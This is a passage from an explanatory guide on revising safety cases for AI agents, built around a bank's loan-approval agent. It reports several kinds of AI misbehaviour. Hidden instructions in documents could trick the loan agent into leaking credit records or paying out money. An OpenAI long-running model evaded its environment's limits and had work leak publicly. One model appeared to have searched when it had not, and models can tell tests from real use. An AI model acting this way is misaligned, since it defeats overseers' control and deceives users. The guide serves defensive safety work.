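A trigger based on change is the easiest to enforce because an organisation can attach it to a step people already have to take. At the bank, the permissions administrator could refuse to grant a new permission until the request cites a new version of the plan. The same rule can cover changes to instructions and tools.

Vendor updates need a different arrangement. Some vendors let customers stay on a fixed version of a model for a time, so the bank can at least choose when to switch. The bank can also run the same small set of applications through the agent every night. A sudden difference in the results would suggest that something has changed, even if nobody announced it.

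Other triggers depend on a measurement. Suppose second officers normally disagree with 4% of the decisions they review, and they review 200 a month. The bank should expect about eight disagreements a month, though some months will have more by chance. If it sets the trigger at 15, it will get a false alarm in fewer than one month in fifty. But if a new fault doubles the true rate to 8%, the bank will have only about a 64% chance of noticing in the first month. A lower trigger would catch the fault sooner but waste more staff time. The bank can choose a trigger by weighing the time an unnecessary review takes against the harm of another month of bad decisions.

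AI laboratories use capability measurements in the same way. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that schedule tests during training and before and after deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI found that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Acting before being sure, as OpenAI did, is sensible when delay could be dangerous, although OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added 20% to the computing work it covered.

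Reviews on fixed dates catch what the other triggers miss, especially slow changes that don't look alarming in any single month. The interval should depend on how quickly the agent and its surroundings change. Quarterly reviews might suit the loan agent in its first year, and twice a year might be enough later.

A team that has to hold a full review after every changed sentence will soon stop taking reviews seriously, so it helps to do a short check first. For a small edit to the agent's instructions, one person could spend half an hour checking the list of assumptions and run the nightly tests, then call a full review only if an assumption has failed.

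### Version 2 of the loan plan: sending email

Six months after launch, the bank's officers complain that they spend their mornings chasing missing bank statements. The bank decides to let the agent request documents by email.

The lending manager looks for entries that assume the agent can't contact anyone outside the bank, such as the entry on hidden instructions. With email, the agent could obey a hidden instruction to send someone else's credit record to the attacker. Applicants' replies give attackers another place to hide instructions. The bank therefore has ordinary software take the email address from the application form, lets the agent see only one application at a time, and screens replies as well as documents.

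The agent may also invent facts. Officers could check a statement in the summary by following its link, but an applicant's email has no such link. If the agent wrongly writes "your loan is approved", the applicant may put down a deposit on a flat. So the bank lets the agent choose only from a few standard requests for documents, and officers write everything else.

The manager also finds a failure that was impossible in version 1, when an officer saw every application. Now an incomplete application waits for the applicant's reply, and someone who rarely reads email may get neither a loan nor a refusal. The bank's figures on refusals wouldn't include that person. The revised plan therefore sends every application to an officer after ten days, complete or not.

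### Version 3 of the loan plan: approving small loans

A year later, the bank wants the agent to approve loans of up to $2,000. It won't let the agent refuse anyone, so an officer decides any application the agent doesn't approve. This protects applicants from automatic refusal, but it changes much more of the plan than email did.

| Entry in version 1 | Version 2: agent may send email | Version 3: agent may approve small loans |
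|---|---|---|
| Employment figure has the wrong meaning | No change | Add test cases in which a wrong figure makes a risky applicant look safe |
| Document hides an instruction | Software chooses the address, the agent sees one application at a time, and the bank screens replies | Software enforces the loan limit, one small loan per person and a daily total. Payments wait a day |
| Agent invents, omits or wrongly weighs a fact | Agent sends only standard requests | Officers decide a random quarter of the eligible loans before payment, without seeing the recommendation |
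| Officer misreads a recommendation | Screen shows which documents the agent has requested | Random quarter also goes to officers, so they can't assume that the agent declined to approve a file |
| Officer accepts without reading | No change | No officer sees most small loans, so the random quarter replaces this check |
| Bank never learns about good applicants it refused | Incomplete applications go to an officer after ten days | Officers continue the trial loans described below |
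| Something not on the list | Switching the agent off also stops unsent email | Switching it off also stops payments, and the bank keeps enough officers to take over |

The hidden-instruction entry has changed twice. The agent originally had no power to approve loans. That safeguard is gone, and the agent can now be tricked into giving away money. Without the limit of one loan per person, a fraudster could apply for forty small loans instead of one large one. The daily total caps the bank's loss if every other safeguard fails.

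In version 1, the team tested the employment figure mainly on consultants, and it wrongly made them look unreliable. The opposite mistake, making unreliable applicants look reliable, was less worrying then because a loan officer might notice suspiciously good figures. Officers no longer review most small loans.

Sending officers only the applications that the agent declined to approve would create a new bias. They would soon learn that any small loan application they received had already failed some test, and might refuse it for that reason. Mixing in randomly chosen eligible applications keeps officers from making this inference and gives the bank its main check on the agent.

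The loss the bank can tolerate determines the size of the random sample. If officers decide a fraction *s* of eligible loans and recognise a fault the first time they see it, an average of 1/*s* affected applications will have arrived when they catch it. At version 1's rate of 5%, that is 20 applications, and the bank would already have paid 19 of them, up to $38,000 in total. At 25%, it is four applications, with three paid, up to $6,000 in total. Officers will miss some faults at first sight, so the real losses would be higher.

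The trial loans in the table are the measure that the lending manager promised in version 1. Before launch, she proposed making small loans to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the bank would otherwise have narrowly refused. The bank loses money on some of these loans, but it learns how such applicants repay. In version 3, officers continue the trial loans, and the bank first lets the agent approve loans in just one branch, because limited use may reveal failures that are not in the table.

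### Safety cases in stages

Safety engineers have formal versions of this process. Defence Standard 00-55, a 1997 British military standard for safety-related software, called for three versions of a safety case. Engineers wrote a preliminary version after defining and reviewing the system's requirements, and an interim version after the initial design and early tests. Just before the system entered service, they wrote an operational version containing the full evidence that the system met its requirements.

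Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, explained the problem with writing the safety case only at the end. Teams that waited sometimes found that they couldn't make a satisfactory argument for the system they had built, and had to redesign it or, in extreme cases, throw away a finished product. He and John McDermid also worked out how to trace a change through a safety argument. Engineers find the evidence or assumption that the change challenges, follow it up to the claims it supports, and decide how to repair them.

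Version 1 of the loan plan resembles a preliminary safety case because the bank wrote it when it had a design but almost no test results. The British stages fit an agent less well after launch. A military system can stay much the same for years in service, but the bank's agent gained two important powers in eighteen months and may have run on several new models. The bank therefore needs a method for revising the safety argument repeatedly.

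### Dynamic safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that a safety case justifies deploying a system only in a given context. The case may therefore need to change when the context does. In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed *dynamic* safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). They borrowed the idea from the makers of self-driving cars.

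The system designed by Cârlan and colleagues connects each claim in a safety case to a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, software flags the claim and any others that depend on it, and people decide what to do. This automates the search for affected entries, which the bank did by reading down a column. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the method in a worked example, using a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities, but did not try it on a deployed system.

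Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Australia's national science agency, extend this approach with reusable templates. Each template links a claim to its evidence through an explicit argument. One set covers updating and redeploying a system, and another covers comparing a system to a baseline when nobody knows the right answers. Lee and colleagues also outline three software tools. A "builder" would update a developer's safety case after each design change or round of tests. A "validator" would help regulators check the safety case, and a "registry" would store approved versions so that auditors could trace changes.

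They apply their approach to an AI system for evaluating government tenders, so it is closer to practical use than Cârlan's example. A case study of one system can show that people can fill in the templates, but not that the updated safety cases catch failures that a careful team with a spreadsheet would miss.

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao argues that a certification process lasting years can't work for teams that release new models weekly or even daily. His framework automates more of the process by having software store each test result in a standard form, with the property tested, a description, the measure, the score, the conditions and a link to the evidence. The link includes a hash, a short code calculated from the tested file. If someone replaces the model, the new hash will differ, so nobody can mistake the old model's score for the new one's.

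The framework also has rules for how safety claims change when developers transform or combine components. Even if a team believes its training data contains no personal information, a model trained on that data might have memorised something sensitive. The software therefore replaces the yes-or-no claim about the data with a measured score for how well the model resists leaking sensitive information. For a claim such as "this system is truthful", developers list the lower-level results it depends on, and the claim fails if any of those results fails. A gate in the release software then blocks any version that doesn't meet the organisation's policy.

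Combining scores is harder. Zhao suggests that when two models vote on an answer, developers might cautiously give the pair the lower of their two scores, so models scoring 0.8 and 0.6 would get 0.6 as a pair. But that score can still be too high. If the pair answers correctly only when both models are right, and attacks that fool one don't fool the other, it will be right only 40% of the time.

Zhao tested the framework with a prototype and a case study of an AI system that looks up documents before answering. The gate blocked versions that broke the policy, which shows that the mechanism can work, but no company has yet shown that the gate would help it notice a real failure sooner. The gate can check only what developers have expressed as a score. It could stop the bank from releasing an agent that scored poorly on hostile documents, but several of the bank's most important assumptions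 concern tired officers and unread letters, and people will have to check those for some time yet.

### What the rules require

Two sets of rules now require developers of the most capable models to revise their safety documents. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. Its signatories agree to keep a general framework and a report on each covered model up to date.

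OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets both sets of rules. The framework contains triggers of all the kinds that a small team might use:

| Trigger | OpenAI's commitment |
|---|---|
| OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined | Assess the risks again and update the model's report as appropriate |
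| Six months pass | Decide whether to update the reports on its most capable models |
| OpenAI releases an updated model, or suspects that a model's risks have materially changed | Possibly run a lighter evaluation to see whether a new report or further mitigations are necessary |
| Twelve months pass | Assess whether the framework itself is still adequate |
| OpenAI makes a material update to the framework | Publish the changes and reasons within 30 days |

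OpenAI's examples of what could undermine the basis for accepting a risk are further training that changes a model's abilities, new uses or connections that increase the risk, and a serious incident. The commitment to update a model's report applies to models covered by the EU Act.

OpenAI doesn't consider a six-monthly update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The exemption for an upcoming release avoids duplicated work because the new model will have its own report. But customers may keep using the old model for months, and its report could then be out of date.

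Six months is a long time for products that change this fast, so the triggers based on change matter more than the dates. Those triggers depend heavily on the word "materially", and OpenAI is the first to judge whether a change is material. A company facing an unpopular delay will be tempted to call a change immaterial. The bank faces the same temptation and can reduce it by writing down examples in advance, such as "any new permission is a material change".

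SB 53 and the Code apply to model developers, so neither would require the bank to revise its loan plan. The EU AI Act separately classifies AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, they will require risk management throughout a system's life, with regular review and updating. Meanwhile, a bank anywhere can start its own review when its vendor issues a new report.

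### Moving the safety case to training

These documents have mostly concerned the release of a model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation earlier, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and developers adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks may require the model to run code or use tools, which makes it an agent before its release. The September incident happened at this stage, so a plan that began at release would have come too late.

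The idea is older than the proposal. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, discussed arguments that companies could use to decide whether to train an AI system as well as whether to deploy it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also included training among the development decisions that a safety case could support. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI itself had already said that systems with "High" capability needed adequate safeguards before deployment and that those with "Critical" capability also needed them during development. The new proposal covers every frontier reinforcement learning run, whatever its measured capability.

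OpenAI wants the documentation to explain how developers will train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it. According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, senior leaders responsible for research and safety would each be able to veto a run. If anyone found a new problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a security vulnerability, OpenAI would immediately start a prepared procedure for pausing all related runs.

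A pause like this reverses the usual default, in which a system runs while people review it. The bank might reasonably keep the agent running after a small rise in disagreements between officers, because a few more days would do limited harm. If it learned that the agent had sent someone's credit record to a stranger, it should stop the agent before starting the review. The plan can specify in advance which failed assumptions require a review and which require a halt.

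OpenAI calls safety cases that meet aviation and nuclear engineering standards an "aspirational north star" and says AI's complexity makes them hard to achieve. Its guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. The commentator thezvi thinks fully adopting the guidelines would greatly improve on current practice, but doubts this would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants a company to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Such attempts would be a good trigger for smaller teams to revise their plans too, since a blocked attack on the loan agent shows what attackers are trying before they do any damage.

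By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before it moved to outside use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the argument for safety changes along the way. During training, the company can't yet be confident of the model's behaviour, so it relies mainly on monitoring and containment, including no live internet access. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment. Like the British stages, this sequence lets a reviewer reject a weak argument before the model gets more freedom.

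OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that all laboratories demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company would set these levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare perplexity scores and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. A laboratory could therefore make a model much more capable without reaching the agreed level, and nobody outside could tell.

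## Using limited release to correct the plan

In version 3 of the loan plan, the bank lets its agent approve small loans in one branch before allowing it to do so anywhere else. The branch gets about 50 small-loan applications a week. If the agent fails in a way nobody listed, the bank would prefer that it happen there, where the failure can affect few people and officers are watching for it.

In a limited release, having few users limits how many people a failure can harm, narrow permissions limit how badly it can harm each of them, and close monitoring shortens the time before somebody steps in. The bank also needs a procedure for pausing, fixing and resuming, or it will learn about failures without correcting the plan.

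Some teams have little evidence of how their agents perform except from real use. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 75% of the teams in its case studies evaluated their agents without a benchmark set (a collection of tasks with known correct results). These teams relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions.

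Even teams that test thoroughly learn some things only after release. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes engineers who tested customer-service agents in simulation. They could run 100 simulated cases in under ten minutes, and they caught broken tool calls before they reached customers. But any tool that could change a record returned an invented response, so the engineers couldn't see how the agents' actions would affect real records.

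### From a failure to a wider release

In the third week of the bank's pilot, an officer opens one of the randomly chosen applications and sees two salaries in the applicant's bank statement, which is for a joint account. She looks up the applicant's wife and finds that the agent approved a loan for her the week before, using the same statement and counting both salaries as hers. The couple were not dishonest, and neither has broken the limit of one small loan per person.

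The lending manager pauses the agent's approvals, and officers decide small loans by hand. She then searches the logs for other applications that share an account and finds three more couples. The failure is a review trigger, so she also rereads the plan and finds that one of its safeguards made the problem harder to notice. Since version 2, the agent has had access to only one application at a time, to keep it from sending one person's data to another. As a result, it could not detect that somebody else had already borrowed against the same income.

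The bank keeps that safeguard and has ordinary software compare account numbers across applications and send any match to an officer. It also adds an entry to the plan, "two applicants rely on the same income". The engineers change the names in the couple's applications and turn them into a test. They confirm that the old version fails the test, then run it on the corrected version. They also rerun the earlier tests in case the correction has broken something else.

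Approvals resume in the same branch, under the same limits. The bank does not expand to five branches yet because it has not seen the correction work with real applicants. It widens access only after the agent meets conditions that the bank wrote down before the pilot.

*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a formal way to set such conditions. Experts grade answers from a pilot, and the organisation sets the highest error rate it will accept among answers released without human approval. It also sets the highest chance it will accept of choosing a release rule that exceeds this rate. The method then tests several rules and, from those that pass, picks the one expected to let the AI handle the most work alone.

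### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI went through the same cycle in 2026 with a model that could work on its own for very long periods, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). About two months before that report was published, OpenAI had announced that it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

OpenAI allowed limited use of the model inside the company and monitored it. While pursuing its goals, the model sometimes took actions that its instructions or environment were meant to prevent. Existing evaluations had not revealed this behavior. OpenAI explains that a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted, and that evaluations designed for shorter tasks may miss such actions.

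The company paused access and used the incidents to write new evaluations. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this model to retain them. Users got a better view of what the model had done in a session and more control over it.

The largest change was to the monitoring. Many safety controls check one action at a time, but a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to something nobody would have approved. At the bank, one email asking an applicant for a missing statement is fine, but fifteen over a weekend are not. OpenAI built a monitor that follows the entire run and can pause it and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

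Staff tested these new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards and was still adjusting the monitor to interrupt users less often.

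This is good evidence that limited use can reveal failures that a well-funded testing programme missed, but much weaker evidence that the corrections worked. The account is OpenAI's own, and it doesn't give the number of users, runs, failures or replayed situations. Without the number of runs, nobody can tell how much several quiet weeks prove. The company also graded the severity of the misses itself, and one it considered minor would have done damage if the command hadn't timed out. Since OpenAI changed the training, the monitoring and the users' controls together, an outsider can't tell which changes helped.

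### Building a library of tests

Smaller teams can also turn incidents into tests, which fits the "prototype-break-fix" cycle that Zunger recommends. In the traditional "develop-test-ship" sequence, testing ends when the product ships, while a team following Zunger's cycle keeps trying to break each version and fixing what fails. He says it is very easy to build AI software that works in the two cases its makers thought of, and much harder to make it work with what real users type.

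He advises teams to build an extensive library of test cases covering intended uses, confused users and attackers. For the bank, a test of intended use might involve a salaried applicant with three complete statements. A confused applicant might enter their annual income in the box for monthly income, and an attacker might hide an instruction in a document. An AI tool can suggest more cases, but people should decide the correct result for each. Microsoft recommends using real data in these tests.

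Anthropic describes a team that regularly runs two sets of tests, one to measure quality and one to check for regressions, which are things that stopped working after a change. The joint-account test belongs in the bank's regression set because the agent should now pass it every time.

The team should write several variations of each failure, since the next failure will rarely look exactly the same. The bank could add cases involving flatmates who share an account, a parent and an adult child, and a couple who apply two months apart.

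In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) gives an example of fixes that were too narrow. He recorded 118 failures, most of them over six weeks, by AI agents that edited his personal files every day. The most common problem was out-of-date documentation. He added an automatic check for one form of it, and a different form appeared within one to nine days. Across all types of failure, 39 recurred after a fix, 8 did not, and the other 71 were too recent or too poorly recorded to judge.

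He also replayed five old failures with and without their fixes. On a current model, the agent completed four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure didn't happen even without the fix. In the fourth, the failure came back without the fix, an automatic check that stopped it every time. The test used one person's files and three runs per condition, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that a team should occasionally remove an old fix in a test environment to see if it is still needed. If nothing goes wrong, the team can retire the fix and keep the test in case the failure returns with a later model.

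An agent can behave differently each time it runs, so one successful rerun is weak evidence that a fix worked. OpenAI notes that its replays would not always lead the model to repeat the same misbehaviour. Suppose an agent invents a fact in a particular file one time in five. Even if a fix did nothing, ten reruns would all come out clean about 11% of the time, and it would take 14 reruns to bring that chance below 5%. The team should therefore measure how often the old version fails the test before it judges the new one.

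### What a clean pilot shows

A pilot in which nothing goes wrong is hard to interpret. In the 1990s, some surgeons claimed to have had no deaths or complications in a series of keyhole operations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that the risk in such a series of *n* patients could still be as high as about 3/*n*, when *n* is above 30.

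The bank used the same rule when it tested its agent with hidden instructions. The rule gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, provided the runs are independent. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

The table applies the rule to a pilot with 50 runs a week, for an agent that will do 10,000 runs a week after full release.

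| Clean runs | Length of pilot | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a week after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 weeks | 3% | Up to 300 |
| 300 | 6 weeks | 1% | Up to 100 |
| 3,000 | Over a year | 0.1% | Up to 10 |
| 30,000 | Over 11 years | 0.01% | Up to 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true failure rate may be far lower. But an agent that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, and it would fail about ten times a week after full release.

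A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Correcting the failure creates a new version of the system, so strictly the team should start counting again. A pilot that needs a correction every two weeks will never collect 300 clean runs on one version, which is a good reason not to widen access yet.

The limits in the table are too optimistic if the runs resemble one another. Suppose the bank's 300 applications come from employees of 12 local employers, 25 from each. Applications from one employer have the same style of payslip, so if the agent reads one correctly, it will probably read the rest correctly. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a group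 are correlated. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 runs count as about 88 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but similarity between runs certainly raises the limit.

Deliberate attacks need similar care. In Kaur's terms, a tester who tries a hundred ways to trick the agent, choosing each one after seeing the last result, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different tester to start from scratch.

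The limits also hold only if later use resembles the pilot. If the pilot branch has few self-employed customers, they might make up 15 of the 300 applicants. Even with no failures in those 15 runs, the failure rate for that group could be as high as 18%, however low the overall rate. If the bank opened the agent to foreign applicants after a pilot that included none, the pilot would set no limit on the failure rate among them.

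The last assumption is that somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long. If the bank's officers notice only half of the agent's mistakes, the limit after 300 apparently clean runs rises from 1% to 2%. The bank already puts deliberate errors in its reviewers' test files, and these can help it estimate the share of mistakes that officers notice.

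### Estimating what the pilot has not found

The bank can plan for another joint account, but a kind of failure it has never seen is more worrying. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. I. J. Good published the classic solution in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's. He divided the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals caught. If an agent's 400 pilot runs include 12 kinds of failure that occurred only once, the chance that the next run will fail in a new way is about 12/400, or 3%.

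A team that checks the estimated chance of a new kind of failure every day, and stops when it looks low enough, will often stop on a day when the estimate is low by luck. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) devised an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often the team checks. They imagine a gambler who bets that the chance is below some level. The gambler loses money while new kinds of failure keep appearing and wins when they stop. Large winnings would be very unlikely if the chance were still above that level, so the team can treat large winnings as evidence that the chance has fallen below it.

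The researchers tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. An AI judge had found failures in these sessions, which the researchers grouped into 538 kinds. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Using a cheaper and less accurate judge for most sessions reduced the number that needed careful labels to 896, but increased the number of sessions to 8,943.

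Coding agents do very varied work, and 538 is a fine-grained division, so a narrow tool like the loan agent would probably need fewer runs. Even so, the result is discouraging for teams that hope to find nearly all failures in a pilot of a few hundred runs. The limit also ignores severity, so the remaining 10% of failures could be trivial or include the worst one. Li and colleagues can correct for a pilot whose tasks differ from later use, but only if the team knows how they differ.

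### Comparing test results with real use

Better tests would reveal more problems before the pilot. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared forecasts from pre-release tests with how OpenAI's models behaved after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had a newer model write the next reply. They measured how often its replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and used those rates as forecasts. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

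The researchers looked at misbehaviour whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a conventional set of difficult prompts. One reason may be that models can recognise conventional tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it identified at least 98.9% of the conventional test runs as tests, but mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests.

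The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For one model, GPT-5.4, assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before did about as well overall as the forecasts. The worst forecast, which was 21 times too low, was for using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched for something. The researchers expected this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and found it in 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they think they can reduce. All the researchers worked at OpenAI, but they fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results and reported the comparison that went against them.

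The evidence for agents is thinner. A separate experiment used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, with a second AI model simulating the tools' responses. When this second model had access to a copy of the code and examples of past responses, a judging model could not tell the simulated sessions from real ones. This shows the simulation was realistic, but the researchers did not check its forecasts for the newer model against that model's later behaviour.

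The bank can use the same method by running last year's applications through each new version before the pilot. This might well have exposed the problem with joint accounts. It could not have shown how officers or applicants would respond to the agent, because last year's officers and applicants were not dealing with it.

### Putting people at risk in order to learn

One objection to limited release is that the bank learns about its mistakes after they affect real people. Applicants at the pilot branch take a risk mainly for the benefit of later customers, and they may not know they are in a pilot.

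Advocates can reply that testing never finds every fault, so somebody will always be the first affected by those that remain, and that a small release limits the damage. The bank can calculate the limit in advance. With 50 applications a week and a maximum loan of $2,000, the agent can't lend more than $100,000 in a week, even if every approval is wrong. The bank can also tell applicants about the pilot, let them choose an officer instead, and promise to correct any mistakes.

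This reply is convincing when the harm is small, visible and reversible. But the $100,000 limits only the bank's loss, and a borrower who gets a loan she can't afford may lose much more than $2,000 through fees and a damaged credit record. She may also miss her first payment months after the pilot has ended and the bank has expanded the agent to every branch. The bank needs to run the pilot for as long as the slowest serious harm takes to appear, or keep the expansion small until then.

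A pilot also cannot show that a rare disaster is rare enough. Kaur calculates that it takes about 300,000 trials without the event to be reasonably sure that it happens less than once in 100,000 trials. If a single occurrence would be intolerable, the bank has to make it impossible or nearly impossible by withholding the permission the agent would need to cause it.

Pausing the agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. During an internal evaluation at OpenAI, some of the long-running model's work reached a public website. OpenAI withdrew it quickly, but other participants in a public contest had already seen it and used the method. Several later record-breaking entries cited it. If the leak had exposed an applicant's credit record instead of a useful idea, the bank could have closed the page just as quickly but couldn't have gotten the record back.

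That leak happened inside the company, where a team might assume that nobody else is at risk. Williams and colleagues warn that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the very harms that an evaluation is meant to forecast. Limits on an agent should therefore apply as soon as engineers connect it to any live system. At the bank, the agent would send its first emails to staff accounts and make its first payments in a copy of the payment system, well before the pilot starts at the branch.

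## Why reviewers find failures that builders miss

The bank discovered the joint-account problem after lending to a husband and wife against the same two salaries. A loan officer who had handled couples' applications, or anyone who shares an account, could probably have predicted it. The engineers had designed the agent to see one application at a time, and they thought about applicants the same way.

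An hour of a reviewer's time costs less than a bad loan and harms no applicant. But it is worth spending only if the reviewer sees something the builders don't.

### What builders and others know

Builders know an agent's intended use better than anyone. They know which database field supplies the length of employment and what happens if a document fails to load, so they find failures that no outsider could. But they tend to picture the people they designed for, such as an applicant with three complete statements and an officer who reads every summary.

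Loan officers know that applicants send phone photographs of bank statements with the bottom cut off, and that officers rush through files on the last day of the month. A fraud investigator knows where criminals buy forged payslips. A debt adviser has met borrowers whose partners pressed them into applying. None of this appears in the agent's specification, so an engineer won't discover it by studying the software.

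### The arithmetic of adding reviewers

Suppose each of *k* reviewers independently has a probability *p* of finding a particular failure. The probability that they all miss it is (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*, so the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. If *p* is 0.3, each reviewer will probably miss the failure, but there is an 83% chance that at least one of five will find it. With four reviewers the chance is 76%, so the fifth adds only seven percentage points.

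Real reviewers are rarely this independent. People who trained together and believe the same things about the customers will miss the same failures. As an extreme case, suppose every reviewer from one department has a 0.6 chance of finding each failure in one half of the total, and no chance of finding any in the other half. Each still finds 30% of all failures on average, but together they can never find more than half, so adding more of them soon stops helping.

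| Reviewers | Share found if all failures are equally easy to find | Share found if half are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

Suppose an outsider replaces one of the five reviewers. The outsider finds each failure in the half that the others can't see with probability 0.6, and finds none of the rest. The share of failures the group finds would rise from 49% to 79%, even though the outsider is no better at reviewing than the others and would find nothing on a test of the failures they already find.

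The formula also leaves out false alarms. Ten reviewers make roughly ten times as many mistaken suggestions as one, but each additional reviewer finds fewer new failures. The people who maintain the plan have to read and answer every suggestion, so eventually adding another reviewer makes the plan worse by exhausting them.

### Nine teams inspect a railway system

Software engineers have tested how much separate reviewers add. In 1990 Johnny Martin and Wei-Tek Tsai had ten teams inspect the same requirements document for a railway traffic control system, and found little overlap between the teams' lists of faults. In *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (1992), Schneider, Tsai and Martin repeated the test with nine teams and a document with a known number of planted faults, which let them measure what the teams missed.

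In *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi describe an experiment in which nine teams of three final-year students each had six hours to inspect a 22-page document containing 99 planted faults. A single team found 35.1% of the faults on average, and all nine together found 77.8%.

Kantorowitz and colleagues then ran similar experiments at the Technion in Israel with two much shorter documents, one describing software for a costume shop and the other an automatic missile launcher. The curves were nearly the same. For the costume shop, one team found 38.9% of the faults and seven found 83.3%. Giving the teams 40 minutes instead of 20 made hardly any difference, which suggests that they were limited by insight rather than time.

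Expertise mattered more. When first-year students inspected the documents, single teams found just over 20% of the faults and seven or eight teams found about 60%. The researchers' model predicts that three teams of final-year students would do about as well as those seven or eight teams. It also predicts that final-year students would find at most about 80% of the faults and first-year students at most about 60%, however many teams take part.

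Nine independent teams, each with a 35% chance of finding any given fault, should together have found 98% of the faults. *Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* (2025) attributes the shortfall to the students' nearly identical training and inspection method. In Kantorowitz's model, the shortfall arises because faults differ in difficulty and some are hard for everyone to find. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but either one gives a manager reason to include reviewers with different backgrounds, since a fault that is hard for nine teams of computer science students to find may be obvious to a train driver.

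The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) followed 88 inspections of telephone-switch software over 18 months at Lucent Technologies. They randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to a team and one or two teams to each piece of code. These choices did not significantly affect how well the inspections found defects, but certain combinations made an inspection take much longer from start to finish.

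Porter and colleagues had to compare defects per thousand lines of code, a measure they consider inaccurate because some code contains more defects. Their reviewers were also experienced programmers with similar backgrounds, all looking for errors in code. A loan plan also covers the behaviour of applicants, officers and criminals, so reviewers with different backgrounds should have more to add. Still, the study is a good reason not to invite a second team like the first.

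### Which differences help

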